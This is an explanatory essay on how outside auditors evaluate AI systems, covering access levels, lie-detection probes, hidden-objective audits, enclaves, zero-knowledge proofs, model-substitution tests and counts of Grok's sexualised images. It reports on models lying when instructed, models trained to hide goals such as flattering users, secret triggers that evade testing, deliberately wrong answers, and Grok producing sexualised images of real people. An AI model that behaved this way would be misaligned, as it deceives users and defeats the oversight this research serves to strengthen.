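*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes the argument mathematically, for failures that occur only in contexts testers rarely sample. For example, a chatbot might give bad advice only to people who write in a certain dialect. If one test prompt in 100,000 uses that dialect, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it, even if the dialect is common among the customers of one housing charity. The paper proves that choosing each prompt based on earlier replies does not remove this limit. It also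 proves that a developer could hide a failure behind a secret trigger that no tester with realistic computing power could find from outside. Inspecting the model's internals can get around these limits in theory, but today's tools may not be able to do it.

Companies have reasons to limit auditors' access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator who learns how to get around a safeguard could leak the method, and one who works for several developers could carry know-how from one to another. Sharing training data could expose personal information to more people. Supervising auditors also takes staff time.

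These risks are not a decisive objection to deeper access. According to Goyal and colleagues, people can already use ordinary API access to extract training data and to train imitations of a model, so only the additional risk from deeper access is relevant. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater danger to trade secrets than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. They also criticise Google for claiming, without evidence, that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code. Google made this claim while lobbying on the EU AI Act in 2021.

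The dispute extends to what auditors may disclose. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they feared findings would reveal trade secrets. Even an auditor with excellent access could therefore give the public little assurance.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes a middle position. It treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, notes that deeper access carries more risk, and examines which audits need it.

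### Measuring what access adds

Goyal and colleagues replaced the human auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could read, how many queries it received, and the probe's size, which they used to measure the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's answers. Higher levels added numerical scores or word probabilities, and then the model's hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation), starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination 64 times and tested the probes on cases outside their training data.

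The first task was to estimate the demographic parity gap between two groups, which can range from 0 to 1. The researchers built 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and allowed 4 to 100 queries per estimate. With moderately large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This is expected, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor who has the outputs already has the relevant information and mainly needs more of it. An auditor measuring how often the energy supplier's chat assistant tells each group about the hardship plan would probably learn more from 10,000 more test messages than from looking at the model's weights.

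In the second task, the developer cheats by answering one query with the model's response to a different one. The energy supplier, for example, could recognise an audit and send every customer in the worse-served group a reply that the model had written for someone in the other group. The probe had to distinguish these substituted responses from honest ones.

Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

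Probes that received only the model's predictions scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had. A bare "yes" or "no" doesn't show which input produced it. On average across the other resources, adding the model's numerical score raised AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, and the first hidden layer, which is closest to the input, by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries also helped, but only up to about 100 per model.

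These gains depend on how cleverly the developer cheats. The researchers had the hypothetical developer choose substitutes that the model was about equally confident in. When they tried a cruder method, the substitutes had unusually low confidence, and the numerical score alone detected them almost perfectly. In both versions, the probe also received the substituted input's internals. A dishonest company might fake those too, although Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing an answer.

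The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Each was asked whether simple statements were true, sometimes with a hidden instruction to deceive the user. For example, when told to lie, Llama replied that Bishkek was a traditional Kyrgyz dish and not a city. The probe was given the question and the reply, but not the instruction, and was used to detect whether the reply was a lie.

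Access to a single hidden layer made the biggest difference, adding 0.13 to AUROC on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts (records of a question and its reply), the probes averaged 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and word probabilities but no hidden layers, they averaged 0.90. With the text of the replies alone, the best average was about 0.86. Combining one hidden layer with 3,000 transcripts raised the score to 0.98.

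Those scores apply only to the kind of lie the probes were trained on. The researchers then tested other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question, or lying about its own character. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When Llama and Mistral gave deliberately wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, the probes did no better than chance. More training data often made these results slightly worse, probably because the probes had learned features specific to the original lies.

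An auditor should be very cautious about a lie detector that a company or researcher has validated on only one kind of lie. A high score on that kind would be weak evidence that the detector could catch a chatbot misleading a customer about a refund.

### The exchange rate between access and queries

Goyal and colleagues describe the three resources as partly "fungible": an auditor can sometimes make up for a shortage of one with more of another. Each curve they plot connects the combinations that give the same audit quality. Comparing two points on a curve shows how many fewer queries an auditor needs when given more access. If more of one resource never improves audit quality, it is not worth negotiating for.

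The lie-detection results show how much the rate can vary. The table gives the average AUROC for the largest probes, taken from the study's detailed results. The second column includes word probabilities.

| Model | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Gemma | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Qwen | 0.98 | 0.88 |

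For Gemma, 30 times as many transcripts helped auditors almost exactly as much as access to one hidden layer. The extra transcripts helped more than the hidden layer for Mistral and far less for Qwen. If a regulator used the rate calculated for Gemma to let every developer offer extra queries in place of internals, it would get a much weaker audit of Qwen.

Knowing how far extra queries and computing power can replace access to a model's internals is still useful in negotiations. If a company refuses that access, an auditor who wants to measure a fairness gap can accept more queries and computing power instead and lose very little. An auditor who wants to detect substituted answers shouldn't accept that offer if the company provides only bare predictions, because no number of queries would help.

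The study has major limitations, most of which are acknowledged in the paper. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, had only five inputs and ran on synthetic data, whereas a chatbot's inputs are practically unlimited. The four language models all had openly available weights and lied mostly because someone told them to. A model that misleads users for other reasons may behave differently inside. The researchers also needed to know the right answers in advance to train their probes, and a working auditor usually doesn't know them.

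The study also tested only part of what auditors ask for. "More access" meant reading more layers while the model answered the same questions. It did not include training the model further, using its weights to search for attacks, or reading training data and company records. The small benefit of access in the fairness task is therefore evidence against demanding access to hidden layers to measure a gap, but not against most of Casper and colleagues' case.

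### Looking inside for bias and hidden goals

Even for fairness, access to a model's internals may help if the auditor wants to know more than the size of the gap between groups on a given set of prompts. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) looked for the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept such as gender. They removed explicit mentions of gender or race from a case, pushed the activations along that direction, and measured how the model's decision changed. If a model ignores gender, pushing its activations along the gender direction should not change its decision.

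Steering was tested on simulated decisions about credit, criminal trials, university admissions and medical questions. In the credit task, ordinary paired prompts found a difference of less than 1% between men and women for Llama 3.1 8B, while steering gave a sensitivity score of 5%, with men more likely to be rated a bad risk. In the trial task, the legal model Saul-7B convicted speakers of African American and mainstream English at rates that differed by under three percentage points. Steering towards the model's representation of Black identity gave a score of about 20% towards conviction.

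These scores show that a decision depends on a concept, but not that real applicants get unequal results. Steering may put the model into a state that no actual application would produce. Saul-7B's score also fell to under 5% when the researchers derived the direction from another dataset. Paired prompts had a worse problem, however. When the prompts stated the speaker's race outright, Saul-7B convicted Black speakers almost 15 points less often, the reverse of what the dialect test found. Steering may be most useful for warning an auditor that a clean result is fragile and that other paired prompts are worth trying.

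Training data and weights may matter more when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this with an "auditing game", in which they gave a model a hidden objective and asked others to discover it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to API access failed. This supports giving auditors deeper access, but the evidence is thin because only a few teams took part and their skill may have differed. The successful team also had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much each helped.

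A later and much larger test had a different result. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat access, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the chat format.

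That tool needed no access to model internals, and none of the tools that needed such access performed nearly as well. One, which tried to steer models towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often ignored useful evidence from a tool or could not distinguish it from noise. Human experts might do better with the same tools. The investigator also had no training data to search, unlike the successful team in the auditing game. If that data helped the team most, the two results are compatible.

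The benchmark also shows that "black-box" access can include two functions that many chat products don't offer: having the model continue raw text, and writing the beginning of its reply. An auditor who negotiates for these functions may gain more than one who gets the model's activations but has no good method for interpreting them.

A hidden layer did help a lot in the lie-detection study, but the probes there were trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled lies, whereas the AuditBench investigator didn't know which behaviour it was looking for. Internals seem most useful when the auditor has a precise question and examples of both answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, accepts that black-box methods perform well but stresses that they can't explain why a safeguard failed. A developer that has to repair the failure needs that explanation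 more than a customer who only wants to know whether the product is safe.

Some evaluators want access to the company as well as the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that serious problems can arise while a company is developing a model or using it internally, before outsiders usually get to test it. It calls for evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo has been preparing to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the argument is convincing for failures of procedure, such as a company neglecting bias reports from its own staff, because access to the finished model would not reveal them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that frontier companies had committed to employee-like access earlier in September 2026.

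### What the reader must take on trust

The EU's Code of Practice provides for evaluators to have appropriate access but doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues propose three levels: black-box access with minimal information for minor updates and low-risk models, grey-box access with substantial information for large increases in ability, and white-box access with comprehensive information for the most consequential releases. They also count time as a form of access, because an evaluator who has only a few days can't design new tests or repeat those with surprising results.

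These levels specify what a company should provide. Readers of an audit report, including one on ethics or transparency, also need to know how much its conclusions depend on the company's honesty. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this, though their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | What the auditors do | What the reader takes on trust | Estimated cost |
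|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system through an API for a few weeks or months and read selected documents | Most of the company's own statements, including that practice matches the documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months on grey-box tests, internal records and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
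| AAL-3, high | Monitor the company for years with white-box access and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Verify continuously, down to the hardware, on the assumption that the company may cheat | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade checks or an unknown flaw in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

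To check the developer's claim that its watermark cannot identify customers, auditors at AAL-1 would probably have to accept a written statement about the keys. At AAL-2, they could read records of how the system assigns keys and ask several engineers about it separately. That should expose a careless mistake, but not a second system that the company had hidden. AAL-3 is meant to uncover most such concealment, and AAL-4 is meant to catch even a company that spends heavily on deceiving its auditors.

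Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods.

AAL-3 is not yet feasible, partly because auditors would need a complete account of how a company uses its computing power. Without one, the company could train an undisclosed model unnoticed. Auditors would also need cryptographic evidence of what each training run did, automatic detection of changes in the models' behaviour, and thorough studies of the models' internals. The AuditBench results suggest that methods for studying internals are still unreliable. AAL-3 also faces organisational obstacles, because it requires several accredited auditors, an oversight body that receives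 unredacted reports, and a source of payment other than the audited company. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 if large investments began soon.

AAL-4 is harder still because auditors can't assume that the company's equipment reports accurately. The proposal includes chips that prove what software they are running, logging software that is mathematically proven correct, and destructive tests of sample chips to look for tampering. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, probably with government involvement. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying arms-control treaties and give late 2027 as the earliest possible date. Until auditors can work at these higher levels, a claim that depends on a company's private records, such as the claim that its list of training data is complete, can be no more reliable than the assumption that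 the company isn't deceiving them.

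## How can auditors see secrets safely and know they tested the real model?

Deeper access puts both sides' secrets at risk. The developer risks having its weights copied, which cannot be undone. The auditor risks revealing its test questions, which the developer could then train the model to answer. Even if both keep their secrets, the auditor may not know whether the tested model is the one customers use. A company could show auditors a better-behaved system than the one it sells, or mix up two versions by accident. Contracts and supervised access solve part of the problem, and researchers have built tools that tie a score to a specific set of weights.

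### Contracts, reading rooms and controlled interfaces

The simplest way to protect a company's secrets is to keep them on its premises. Auditors read training records or source code in a supervised room and sign terms on what they may copy and publish. The Illinois audit law lets developers require such arrangements. They suit documents well, because an auditor can check a data licence without keeping a copy, but are clumsier for testing a model, which may take thousands of runs over several weeks.

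A controlled research interface lets auditors study a model's internals while the weights stay on the company's server. The auditor sends requests of agreed types, such as "run these 1,000 prompts and return the activations of layer 20", and the server logs each request and limits how much data leaves. Goyal and colleagues found that a single hidden layer gave their lie detectors most of the benefit of deeper access, so the interface could be quite narrow if their results carry over to commercial models. Auditors could query training data in the same way, for example by asking how many documents contain a certain home address and receiving a number instead of the documents.

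These arrangements protect the company much better than the auditor. Whoever runs the server can read the test questions. A contract can forbid the developer to train on them, but the auditor would struggle to detect a breach, so it should not reuse the questions.

The interface also doesn't show which model is behind it. The auditor can ask for deployment records and interview engineers. However, *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an overview by the consultancy noze, points out that a cloud service's log proves that somebody called a model, but not which weights produced the reply.

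### An audit inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer with encrypted memory, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit designed around one. The audit relies on cryptographic fingerprints, or hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. Changing a single weight gives a model a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the weights.

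Suppose the developer of the model behind the energy supplier's chat assistant wants to prove its score on a hidden bias test. The audit could run like this:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, and the auditor publishes one of the test questions and the scoring program.
2. The enclave starts up from software that anyone can inspect and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs a statement of which software is running and which key belongs to it, so both sides can check that they are dealing with a genuine enclave.
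3. The developer encrypts the weights for that enclave and sends them in. The auditor does the same with the questions and the scoring program. Neither can read the other's files.
4. The enclave recalculates the fingerprints, runs the questions through the model and works out one overall score.
5. The chip signs a statement linking the fingerprints to the score, which goes into a public log.

The first step isn't strictly necessary, because the enclave calculates the fingerprints anyway. But it prevents either side from quietly swapping its files after seeing an early result it dislikes.

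The log alone would show only that a model with this score exists. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the developer therefore also serves the public from an enclave. This second enclave compares the fingerprint of the weights it receives with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Customers can then get a signed statement with each reply that links the reply to the audited model and its score.

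Schnabl and colleagues ran the prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclaves had limited memory and no graphics processor (GPU), so the researchers compressed the model to four bits per weight. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The ratio in the paper's introduction is 21.7, but according to the paper's price table, that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The researchers expect enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

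I think the compression is a bigger problem than the cost. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly and the full model 58.9%, although other differences in the set-up may explain part of the gap. Toxic replies were about equally common, at 12 and 13 out of 500, but with so few cases the test could easily miss a real difference. An enclave can certify that the compressed model was made from the full one, but the compressed model's score is only an estimate for the model that customers use.

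### What a signed score establishes

A reader of the public log can conclude that a model with a particular fingerprint got a particular score on a particular test, without having to trust the developer's or the auditor's account of the run.

The reader has to trust the company that supplies the secure hardware, which was Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have found ways to attack enclaves, including by tampering with memory. According to noze, Nvidia's documentation for its H100 chip excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its enclave's protections. This matters if a developer hosts the audit in its own data centre, where its staff can touch the machines. Repeating the audit on chips from several makers would let readers choose which signature to trust. But it would also put the secrets in several enclaves, and a thief would need to break into only one to steal them.

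The signature also doesn't improve the test. If all the questions are in English, or the scoring program misses half the insults, the enclave will certify a misleading score. Readers can't judge the questions for themselves, just as they can't judge AILuminate's secret prompts. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand, so at least someone besides the auditor reviews the questions.

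Finally, an enclave audit of the finished assistant would have to fingerprint the energy supplier's own instructions, data and filters as well as the weights. Any change to these would produce a new fingerprint, making it obvious when an audit result no longer applied. But a supplier that adjusts its instructions every week would need a new audit each time.

### Proving a score without revealing the weights

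Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) defines them as a technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an audit, the statement might be "the weights with this fingerprint turn this prompt into this reply".

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to build an evaluation from such statements. Software translates the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions that describe every step of its calculation. The developer runs the model on each test item and uses the secret weights to generate a proof that the reply satisfies all the conditions. Anyone can check the proof with a public key, which takes far less time than generating it. Forging a proof for a false reply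 is practically impossible if the cryptography is sound.

The developer can publish a separate proof for each test item or combine them into one proof of the overall score. Separate proofs let outsiders see every answer and look for problems that the developer never mentioned. For example, they could find that a face-recognition model with high overall accuracy does much better on white and male faces. A combined proof would hide that. It is also much harder to produce for a chatbot, because it has to cover the scoring of long replies as well as the replies themselves.

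Unlike an enclave, this method doesn't keep the questions secret from the developer, who needs them to run the model. The developer should therefore publish the fingerprint before the auditor hands over the questions. If the developer then retrains the model on the questions, the fingerprint will change. The auditor will need new questions for the next audit because the developer has seen these.

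South and colleagues propose linking the score to the public service by letting customers or auditors challenge the company to prove that a past reply came from the audited weights. If a company used another model for 10% of its replies, 30 random challenges would expose it with a probability of about 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰), as long as it had to keep its original replies and couldn't predict which ones people would challenge.

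### Are the proofs fast enough?

In 2024 these proofs were far too slow for chatbots. The largest language model that South and colleagues tested had 250,000 parameters, and proving a single token took about 46 minutes. Another system from that year, zkLLM, could produce proofs for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM's proving time at 388 seconds for one run of the model.

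Newer systems work on much larger models. VerInf proved a run of Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, according to 智东西's Chinese news report *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers from several other institutions released FlashProve, which they tested on the same model. Solberg (2026) described a third system in *Sable* the same month.

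| System | Model size (parameters) | What it proved | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 1 token | 46 minutes | 0.7 MB |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One run | 6.5 minutes | 0.2 MB |
| VerInf | 400 billion | A run over 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours | 93.6 GB |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | A request of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, averaged over a batch | 19 MB |
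| Sable | 32 billion | A request of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB |

The table gives only a rough idea of progress because the hardware differed greatly. VerInf, for instance, ran on a small desktop machine and FlashProve on a data-centre GPU. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a customer can check a FlashProve proof in about 20 seconds without a GPU. Making the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Few companies would pay for that on every reply, but an audit covers far fewer replies. If each prompt and reply came to 1,024 tokens, FlashProve could process AILuminate's 12,000 prompts in about 31 hours on one GPU. At Sable's rate of 6.4 cents per request, 12,000 longer conversations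 would cost about $770. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason to reject these proofs for a one-off audit, at least for models of the sizes tested.

A more serious limitation is what the proofs cover. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser rule. Solberg also notes that FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that chatbots normally make between likely words, and that it would accept a reply that the provider had cut short. Sable checks all of this. Solberg built Sable and has an interest in the comparison, but also names FlashProve's advantages, including that it hides the weights. Sable doesn't hide them, and a developer that used it on a secret model would leak the weights after about 20,000 proofs. The 12,000 proofs for AILuminate would be more than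 half that number.

Both systems also base their proofs on a converted version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model picks a different most likely token from the ordinary version in 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's does so in 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text. Differences like these may have little effect on an average score, since Solberg found drops of less than two percentage points on two standard benchmarks with other models. But a proven result strictly applies to the model customers use only if the company serves them the converted version too.

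Mistakes in the software are another risk. The FlashProve team verified the protocol's security with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments. But according to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match. The start-up Attestable has been less open. In August 2026 it announced that it had solved the problem of making zero-knowledge proofs practical, and reported fast results for a 31-billion-parameter model. noze found that Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything that would let others repeat the benchmarks.

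Spot checks take much less computation than complete proofs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the company takes about 6 milliseconds to commit to a fingerprint of the model's whole calculation, then reveals the parts that the checker selects. A spot check can miss a change elsewhere in the calculation, and it reveals some of the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also proves only a sample of the model's layers. Its largest test, on a model with 70 billion parameters, was run only once.

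### Comparing a public service with a reference model

Enclaves and cryptographic proofs both need the company's cooperation. Outsiders can instead use statistical tests to check whether an online service behaves like a particular reference model. For open models such as Llama, they can run the reference model themselves.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared repeated replies to the same prompts. Their standard task used 25 fragments of Wikipedia text, which the models had to continue, and about 10 replies per prompt from each side. To measure how alike two replies are, the test counts the positions at which they match. It then calculates:

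> distance = similarity within the reference's replies + similarity within the service's replies − 2 × similarity between the two

Suppose two replies from the same source match in 12 positions on average, but a reply from the service and one from the reference match in only nine. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To check whether chance could explain it, the tester shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If almost no shuffle gives a distance as large as 6, the service is probably running something different.

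In simulations, this test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked model. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to audit 31 commercial services offering four Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit. The test flagged 11 services. With a false-alarm rate of about 1%, fewer than one false alarm would be expected among the 31. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

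Compression, a watermark or a badly implemented setting can all change a model's replies, and the test cannot tell them apart, so these results don't show that anyone cheated. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a different test. For each prompt, the tester gets one reply from the service and typically 100 from the reference model, then ranks the service's reply among them by how likely the reference model is to produce it. If the service is running the reference model, every rank should be equally common over many prompts. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, this test requires the reference model's word probabilities, while Gao and colleagues' test needs only replies. The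 queries look like ordinary use, so a dishonest provider would find it harder to recognise the test and respond with the genuine model.

Outsiders can't run the weights of closed models such as GPT or Claude themselves, but they can compare a reseller's model with the developer's official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for unofficial resellers. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" both gave statistically different answers from OpenAI's own on mathematics and science questions. If the energy supplier bought its model from such a reseller, a bias audit of the official model might not apply to the supplier's assistant.

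*KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. In trials with 16 commercial services, the method caught all 155 model substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Sixteen clean comparisons are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 17%, so an auditor should repeat the test before accusing anyone.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because it covers only the prompts the tester sent, on the days the tester sent them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines providers who swap in a different model for only some requests, which makes the swap harder to detect.

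None of these comparisons shows that a developer's official service runs the model that the auditor examined. To check this, the auditor could save a few hundred replies during the audit and later send the same prompts to the public service from an ordinary account. Gao and colleagues suggest a similar comparison to detect changes in a service over time. The auditor would have to use the same instructions and settings both times, and the company would have to explain any difference. This costs almost nothing, so I would include it in every model audit.

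### From prototypes to audits

Pilots have mostly tested the technology rather than audited a company. Nearly all the demonstrations used models that anyone can download, such as Llama and Qwen, so a leak would have done little harm. In a 2023 project, OpenMined, which develops privacy tools, used enclaves for evaluation, but Schnabl and colleagues criticise the project as too specific and hard to reproduce. Their own prototype was an experiment by university researchers, and no developer or regulator took part.

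Companies have more experience using enclaves to protect their own weights and their users' data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research on servers that must prove they are trustworthy before they can read encrypted data. According to noze, Google described a similar check for its Private AI Compute service in November 2025. An audit enclave needs much of the same technology, but it must also accept an outsider's hidden tests and publish a signed result.

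Companies may also want to prove claims to regulators. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs like FlashProve's could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. The same proofs could support claims about bias or harmful content if someone has designed a good test.

More than 100 researchers, officials and company employees contributed to a consensus on AI safety research after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They agreed that secure infrastructure can give outside auditors deeper access with limited security risk, and that practice lags behind what is already possible. They said the remaining tasks are to decide what level of access each evaluation needs and to do the engineering. Regulators could start by requiring developers to register a fingerprint of each model they release. An auditor could later use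 the fingerprint to check which model a signed score belongs to, and it would reveal nothing useful about the weights.

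## Can outsiders test without the company's permission?

Enclaves, proofs and reading rooms require the company's agreement, but academics, journalists and campaign groups often test products without asking. They choose the question, and the company can't narrow the scope or edit the report. Their evidence is limited, though, because with black-box access they can show that a product did something, but usually not why, or how often it does so in conversations they can't observe.

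### Ordinary accounts, test accounts and donated data

The simplest method is to sign up as a customer, send prompts and save the replies. Testers can also use scripted test accounts, where software does this from many accounts that differ in one respect. For example, half the accounts might give the user's age as 15 and half as 35, to see whether a chatbot treats teenagers differently. Both methods show how the product responds to testers, and testers have to guess what real users ask.

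Outsiders can also study data that users donate. Volunteers install a browser extension that records what they see, or download their own chat history and pass it on. These volunteers are not a random sample of users, and their chats may contain private details about themselves and other people.

Some audits don't require an account with the company. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites associated with deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" such material. Only eight had manipulated sexual images of themselves online at the time. Others appeared, for example, on pages that linked their portrait to a tool for making such images. Both findings are worrying, but a reader who sees only the headline figure of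 one in six women could easily mistake it for the share who had manipulated images online.

### Counting Grok's sexualised images

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, X let users edit any posted image with Grok in one click. People began asking it to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Outsiders could therefore count its output, which is impossible with most chatbots because their replies are private.

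*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), published for the research group AI Forensics, was the earliest of three counts. The second was the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), and the third was *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate.

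| Count | Dates of the images | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |

All three used AI models to sort the images and had people check some of the results. Conger and colleagues applied the share they found to the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, and estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. In the previous nine days, Grok had posted only about 312,000 images of any kind.

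The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 images from 4.6 million. It classed 12,995 as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images of likely children. Each sampled image represents about 231 on X, which gives estimated totals of 3 million and 23,000. Because the second estimate is based on only 101 images, sampling error alone could put that total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

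Sampling error in the larger total is only about 30,000 images, but the classifier could introduce a much larger error. The Center reports that the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed images and false alarms, is 95%. With that score, the total could be about 10% too high or too low, or off by some 300,000 images.

Definitions affect the figures even more. The Center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so an ordinary beach picture would count. TechSpot reported a share of 85% from another researcher, Genevieve Oh. None of these figures measures how many images were non-consensual or illegal. The Center did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell who had consented. Bouchaud did read prompts, and found men asking Grok to sexualise photographs that teenage girls had posted of themselves.

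Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, overstates the Center's figure by writing that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and covers sexualised images of people who appear to be children, whether or not the images are illegal.

### What happened after the counts

X restricted Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January, and about a week later said it had stopped the Grok account from showing real people in revealing clothing. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that the British regulator opened its case on 12 January, after "widespread reports". The two largest counts appeared on 22 January, so they can't have caused any of these steps, but they did show the scale of the problem.

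Eleven months later, neither of the main European investigations had led to a penalty. In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, after X closed a gap in its age checks that Ofcom had found during the investigation. It has made no finding on the remaining duties. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, the regulator also warned that current law restricts what it can do about standalone chatbots. The European Commission had not decided its case by early December. Vergnolle notes that X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act never mentioned Grok.

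Outsiders kept testing, and their results suggest that X's fixes were incomplete. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities still on Grok's website. In September, a Canadian child-protection centre found that Grok still generated banned content, according to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters tests in which Grok made sexualised images even when the user said the person had not consented.

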